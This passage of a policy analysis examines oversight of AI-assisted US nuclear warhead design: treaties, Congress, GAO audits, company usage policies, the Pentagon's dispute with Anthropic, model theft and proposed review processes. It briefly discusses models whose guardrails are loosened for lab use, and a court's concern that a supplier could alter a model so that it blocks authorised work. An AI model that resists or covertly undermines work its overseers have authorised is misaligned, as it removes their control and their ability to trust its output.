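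They are much less clear about the weapons laboratories. The third principle also includes a commitment to strategic stability, which might count against a rushed programme of new warheads. But Williams believes fast design is stabilising, so he could endorse the principle without changing his plans.

More than a dozen Nobel laureates signed the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026) in Rome on July 16, 2026 (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, *AI for peace*, 2026). The declaration states that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It also calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into command and launch systems.

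The declaration also calls on nuclear-armed states to stop "renewed arms racing" and resume negotiations, and calls for restraint in AI's "most destabilizing applications". These passages could apply to AI-assisted warhead design if such design feeds an arms race, but the declaration doesn't specify this. Because the declaration isn't binding, the vagueness has no legal effect, but it lets a government claim that its design work falls outside the appeal.

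AI in launch decisions is easier to discuss than AI in warhead design because most governments can promise human control over launch without giving anything up. In November 2024, the leaders of the United States and China agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) calls this an encouraging precedent but notes that the statement didn't define how human control should work in practice. A promise not to use AI in warhead design would require the United States to stop something it is already doing, and nobody could easily check whether other countries had stopped too.

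The European Leadership Network suggests starting with voluntary steps, such as exchanging national principles on human control and giving notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems. Each nuclear power could similarly state whether it uses AI to design nuclear components, whether it is developing a new type of warhead, and whether it plans to certify that warhead without a nuclear test. The United States has already published much of this about itself, so it would reveal few secrets by going first. Rivals couldn't verify every answer, but they could ask more specific questions about these statements than about a press release that promises weapons in months.

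## Who oversees a government's own use of AI in weapon design?

Treaties barely limit AI-assisted warhead design, so most limits have to come from inside each government. In the United States, several bodies must approve, fund or audit a new warhead, but none appears to have a specific duty to check what AI contributed to the design. The other nuclear powers publish much less about how they oversee such work.

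### Approval, money and audit

The Nuclear Weapons Council, the joint body of the Defense and Energy departments, decides whether a new warhead may go from study to full-scale engineering. The President approves the size and make-up of the stockpile.

Congress controls NNSA's funding. It generally authorises the spending in a yearly defence act and provides the money in a separate energy and water bill, according to the Congressional Research Service. NNSA asked for $32.8 billion for fiscal year 2027, but a House bill would provide 17% less and a Senate committee's version 12% less. A law from the early 2000s also requires the Energy Department to ask specifically for money to develop a new or modified weapon, which makes it harder to fund one quietly from general research money.

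Lawmakers sometimes want more weapons than the Pentagon does. According to FAS's *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 authorised $210 million for a nuclear-armed cruise missile for which the Pentagon had requested no discretionary money. The act also required a first, limited deployment by 2032, two years ahead of the earlier deadline. A committee impatient for a weapon may not closely examine how the laboratories speed up its design.

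| | Main role | What it can probably see of AI in design |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons laboratories | Design warheads and review each other's work | Everything they choose to record |
| NNSA | Directs and pays the laboratories | What the laboratories report, and anything else it asks for |
| Defense Department | Sets requirements and shares in approval | The options on offer, with their expected performance, cost and schedule |
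| Congress | Authorises and provides the money | Budgets, reports and classified briefings |
| GAO | Audits costs, schedules and management | Documents and interviews on the subjects it audits |

Even NNSA oversees weapon design indirectly, because contractors run the laboratories. Its federal staff oversee about 59,000 contractor employees at eight sites, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026). When NNSA asked the sites how much extra scientific staff and equipment they would need over 20 years, the laboratories interpreted the question differently, and officials thought the answers too unreliable to include in their plan. A question about how much AI contributed to a design is even vaguer, so NNSA would have to define its terms carefully to get useful answers.

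New buildings are also easier to spot in a budget than new software. An NNSA construction project costing more than $50 million has to pass five formal decision points. Los Alamos has a preliminary estimate of $500 million to $680 million for a new supercomputer building, which Congress could hardly overlook. The licence for an AI model, or the few months an engineer spends connecting it to a simulation, could easily go unnoticed in a much larger budget line.

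### What Congress and the auditors have said about AI

The clearest rule Congress has made for NNSA's use of AI restricts spending. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117* reproduces a provision that lets NNSA spend its AI funds only on its nuclear security missions. Its laboratories may still support AI programmes at agencies outside the Energy Department, if those agencies pay the full cost and the nuclear work doesn't suffer. The provision keeps the weapons budget from being spent on general AI research, but it doesn't require anyone to review a design that AI produced.

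The same act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–60* (2025), is much more exact about production. It requires the Secretary of Energy to ensure that Los Alamos can make at least 30 plutonium cores a year and a plant in South Carolina at least 50. So Congress is willing to write detailed rules for the weapons programme, and could write some for AI-assisted design.

Early proposals for fiscal year 2027 would have given lawmakers more information about contracts and less about long-term plans. A May 2026 subcommittee draft in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would let NNSA make research and prototype agreements outside the usual procurement rules. From March 2028, the agency would have to give Congress a yearly list of these agreements, with the participants, purpose and amount of each. If NNSA bought an AI tool this way, Congress would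 learn the supplier and the price, but not which weapon parts the tool had helped to design.

The draft would also require the government to produce its main report on nuclear modernisation every four years instead of every two. A rapid programme could then start and deliver a weapon between two reports. The draft's sections for NNSA did not mention AI. The House Armed Services Committee proposed a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, but placed it in its provisions for the Defense Department. On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise text of the whole bill, which had not yet become law.

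The Senate committee's request for a briefing on NNSA's use of AI in weapons design addresses oversight more directly than any of these provisions. A briefing can cover classified details, and members can ask follow-up questions. But it happens only once, and the briefers choose the examples.

GAO has reviewed related work at NNSA but has not audited the use of AI in weapon design. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (December 2024) examined five warhead modernisation programmes and found that NNSA had no formal process for identifying the technologies most critical to them. It recommended that NNSA create one. Such a process might still miss AI, because people usually apply the term "critical technologies" to those that a weapon contains or that a factory needs to make it. A model that suggested the shape of a part would not be in the finished weapon.

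In its July 2026 audit of the laboratories' facilities and staff, GAO noted that NNSA had issued an AI strategy in March 2024, and found it unclear how far the Genesis Mission would change the agency's plans for high-performance computing. NNSA promised a full analysis of its scientific workforce by December 2027. The analysis matters for oversight because checking AI's proposals takes experienced people, and NNSA doesn't yet have a reliable estimate of how many it will need.

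Official policy on AI is firmer about launching nuclear weapons than about designing them. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 added that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for positive human action to carry out such a decision, but neither rule applies to weapon design.

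Williams writes that AI "can be used virtuously" to design and build warheads, while only the President may decide whether to use them. But Congress can't learn from the President's authority over launch whether anyone competent checked the design.

### One model, two sets of rules

A member of the public who asked a chatbot to help design a warhead would break the rules of at least two leading AI companies. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid people to use its services to develop weapons, explicitly including nuclear ones, and Anthropic's policy of September 2025 has a similar ban. Google's policy of December 2024 forbids dangerous or illegal activities but doesn't name nuclear weapons. In February 2025, Google also dropped an older promise not to develop AI for weapons. All three companies revise these documents often.

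Weapons designers at Los Alamos would plainly violate OpenAI's public terms, so the laboratory must have different ones. Williams says that the commercial model used for Aires Tide came with guardrails "specially configured for national security use cases". This suggests that the model may answer questions the public version would refuse, since people who maintain warheads would have little use for one that wouldn't discuss them.

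Williams doesn't say what "configured" means, and the licence is not public. The company might have trained a separate version that refuses less, removed a filter outside the model, or changed the instructions the model receives. It might also have added restrictions, such as limits on who can use the model and for what.

He wanted to reassure readers that nobody outside the laboratories could get anything useful by telling an AI to design a nuclear weapon. The guardrails may also restrain the laboratories' own staff, but he gives no example of a request that the laboratory version would refuse.

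### Who can enforce a company's terms?

An AI company can read suspicious conversations on its public service, close accounts and update its filters overnight. OpenAI could do none of this remotely after delivering its model to Venado, because the supercomputer has no outside connection. The company had to rely mainly on the contract, on any employees with clearances whom the laboratory let in, and on its freedom not to supply the next version.

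OpenAI described a tighter arrangement when it agreed to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks in early 2026. It would keep control over its safety measures, run the models through the cloud and have cleared staff "in the loop", according to a statement in mitú's *The United States government is mad that Anthropic won't let them use*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the terms included bans on domestic mass surveillance and a requirement for human responsibility for the use of force, Salem reported. This arrangement would give the company a much better chance of noticing a violation than it has with a copy on an isolated machine. But the limits Altman named concern surveillance and the use of weapons, so they would not stop a designer from asking about a warhead.

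A company that discovered a breach of its terms would struggle to prove it in public, because much of the evidence would be classified. It could complain privately or withdraw, but it might lose a great deal of government business either way.

Perhaps AI companies should have only limited power over how the government uses their models in weapon design. Designing warheads is lawful work for the National Nuclear Security Administration, and voters did not choose OpenAI's executives to set nuclear policy. But a company knows its model's weaknesses better than its customers do, and a buyer who wants "any lawful use" still needs to hear about them. It would make more sense for the contract to require the company to report known technical faults, and for Congress to decide which weapons the country should design.

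### The dispute over Claude

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a government can respond when a supplier limits its use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court's account of the dispute, reports that Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security work but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Anthropic refused in February. In March, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, and his department ordered its products removed within 180 days.

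The "supply-chain risk" label that the Pentagon gave Anthropic is normally for companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). In August a California judge called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) covers both rulings. Administration officials also differed that month. The Commerce Secretary suggested that Anthropic and President Trump were "in tune", while a senior Pentagon official insisted that the label stood (Alder, 2026, *Anthropic faces different government responses as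 Pentagon battle continues*).

Neither of Anthropic's two bans covered warhead design. Even the nuclear example that reportedly brought the dispute to a crisis was about using weapons, specifically whether the military could rely on Claude to help shoot down an incoming missile.

The effect on the Energy Department is harder to establish. Hegseth's label applied to his own department and its contractors, but the President's order to stop using Anthropic's technology covered every agency. At the time, Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). Briefly's *Anthropic's Claude for Enterprise expands deployment at Lawrence Livermore* listed nuclear deterrence among the research areas Claude was meant to help. The Energy Department has apparently not published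 the outcome of its review.

There is no public sign that the dispute delayed a weapon. Aires Tide probably relied on an OpenAI model, and OpenAI quickly replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon. Livermore's staff may have lost a tool they liked, which would inconvenience ordinary research and coding. The loss would be more serious if a design team had built its whole method around one company's model.

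The appeals court's reasoning is still relevant to the laboratories. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised. A company can't alter a copy already installed on an isolated computer, but it could change the next version before delivery. A laboratory should therefore test every new version on problems whose answers it knows, whether it fears sabotage or only an ordinary fault.

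### Archives, stolen models and suppliers

Isolation protects classified computers well, but not perfectly. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that they are "not immune to cyberattacks" and that much AI development happens on less protected systems around them. An intruder might steal useful material from a company or university partner without accessing a weapons network.

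CSIS also warns that if a foreign hacker broke into a laboratory's unclassified system to steal a commercial AI model, American officials might mistake the break-in for reconnaissance of nuclear systems and respond more harshly than they would to ordinary industrial spying. CSIS suggests that the prospect of a harsher response could deter some attacks, but it would make a misunderstanding more dangerous.

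The planned digital archive of nuclear records would also be a tempting target for spies. A spy who wanted the lessons of many old tests would now have to find and copy papers in several places. A searchable archive would put those papers in one place, and an AI assistant could help the spy find the important ones.

A thief might instead take a model trained on the archive, since the model could fit in a briefcase. It would be less reliable than the records, because models can reproduce their training data inaccurately, but the thief could query it as often as they liked. If its guardrails had already been loosened for laboratory use, it would probably refuse fewer requests than a public model.

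Laboratories normally limit people to the secrets their work requires. If engineers train one model on every project's secrets, an insider with clearance for only one project may learn about another just by using the model. It is safer to keep the secrets in a database and let the model retrieve only the documents that each user may see. The laboratory can then change a person's access when they change jobs, whereas it is difficult to remove information from a trained model.

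The laboratories already use isolated networks, restrict who can see a model's output and keep some of their most sensitive records off accessible networks. CSIS recommends strict approval and identity checks for users of a proposed national cloud for scientific data, and would keep the most sensitive information at the laboratories. It also recommends that the government treat leading AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would give them more federal help against hackers. These measures are sensible, but identity checks do little to prevent misuse by employees who are entitled to log in.

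Dependence on suppliers creates problems over the longer term. A laboratory that has its own copy of a model can keep using it after a dispute with the company that supplied it, but the copy will soon be outdated, and only the company can easily provide a better one. A warhead may also stay in service far longer than any AI product, as the W88 has, which is still in the stockpile after nearly 40 years. If engineers in the 2060s find a fault in a part that AI designed in 2026, they may want to rerun the original work, so the laboratory should keep the model and its supporting software as well as the drawings.

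### What would better oversight look like?

The easiest improvement would be to record what AI contributed to each design. The Energy Department already wants its design software to log the reasons for design choices. A useful record would also include the model version, the data it used, how many candidate designs it examined and who chose the final one. The number of candidates matters because a longer search tends to exaggerate the merits of its best result. Software could collect most of this information automatically.

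These records would be highly sensitive, since a foreign designer could learn a good deal from a list of rejected warhead designs. They would also be too long to read in full, so reviewers would need a short summary and the freedom to inspect any samples they choose.

Someone also has to judge whether the record supports the design. The laboratories review each other's weapons, but that may not be enough if both use the same commercial model, so outside scientists with clearances could help. JASON, an independent group that has advised the government since 1960, reviewed the ageing of plutonium cores in 2006, and a review of AI-assisted design would be a natural next task. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists a section of the compromise defence bill that would change the group's advisory role. Reviewers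 could keep the results of some old nuclear tests out of a model's training data and see how well it predicted them.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* makes the broader proposal that every nuclear-armed state hold regular, independent reviews of how AI could contribute to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The proposal mainly concerns intelligence, warning and decisions in a crisis. But some protections against accidental detonation are built into a weapon's design, so reviewers could reasonably ask whether AI had shaped any of them. They would not normally ask whether the weapon would perform as intended, or whether the country needed it.

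Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group near the Livermore laboratory, fears that an AI summary could omit a hazard from a safety plan and leave workers without proper protection. It asks for clear standards on when staff may use AI, independent verification, written statements of uncertainty and accountability for bad recommendations. It also notes that classified data and proprietary software can keep AI-assisted work out of normal public review. The group opposes much of Livermore's work, but its requests would be reasonable even to someone who supports building new warheads.

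The strongest practical objection to more review is the time it takes. *NNSA's Brandon Williams Urges Faster AI Procurement Under Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) reports that Williams has called for faster purchases of AI. NNSA's rapid team has two years to demonstrate a new system, and GAO's latest audit took about 21 months, from October 2024 to July 2026. An audit of that length that began on the same day as a rapid project would finish about three months before the demonstration was due, too late to influence most of the design.

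Reviewers could avoid much of the delay by joining a project at the start. The Nuclear Weapons Council could also require a classified statement of AI's contribution, with an independent opinion on it, before a warhead entered full-scale engineering. Officials already have to decide whether to proceed at that point, so this shouldn't add much delay. If the opinion was unfavourable, a delay of a few months would be much less disruptive than discovering the problem during production.

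Congress could ask for the same documents, and it has some leverage. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, has spent months asking lawmakers for more money. Lawmakers could make some of that money conditional on a yearly classified report on AI in weapon design, with a short public version.

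Secrecy would require the public version to omit more than the classified one. NNSA could still disclose how many weapon programmes use AI in design, whether outsiders have reviewed the tools, and how often reviewers rejected an AI proposal. Officials may reply that even this information would help a rival judge American progress. That concern is fair for some details, but it is less persuasive because NNSA displayed its AI-designed test vehicle on the National Mall.
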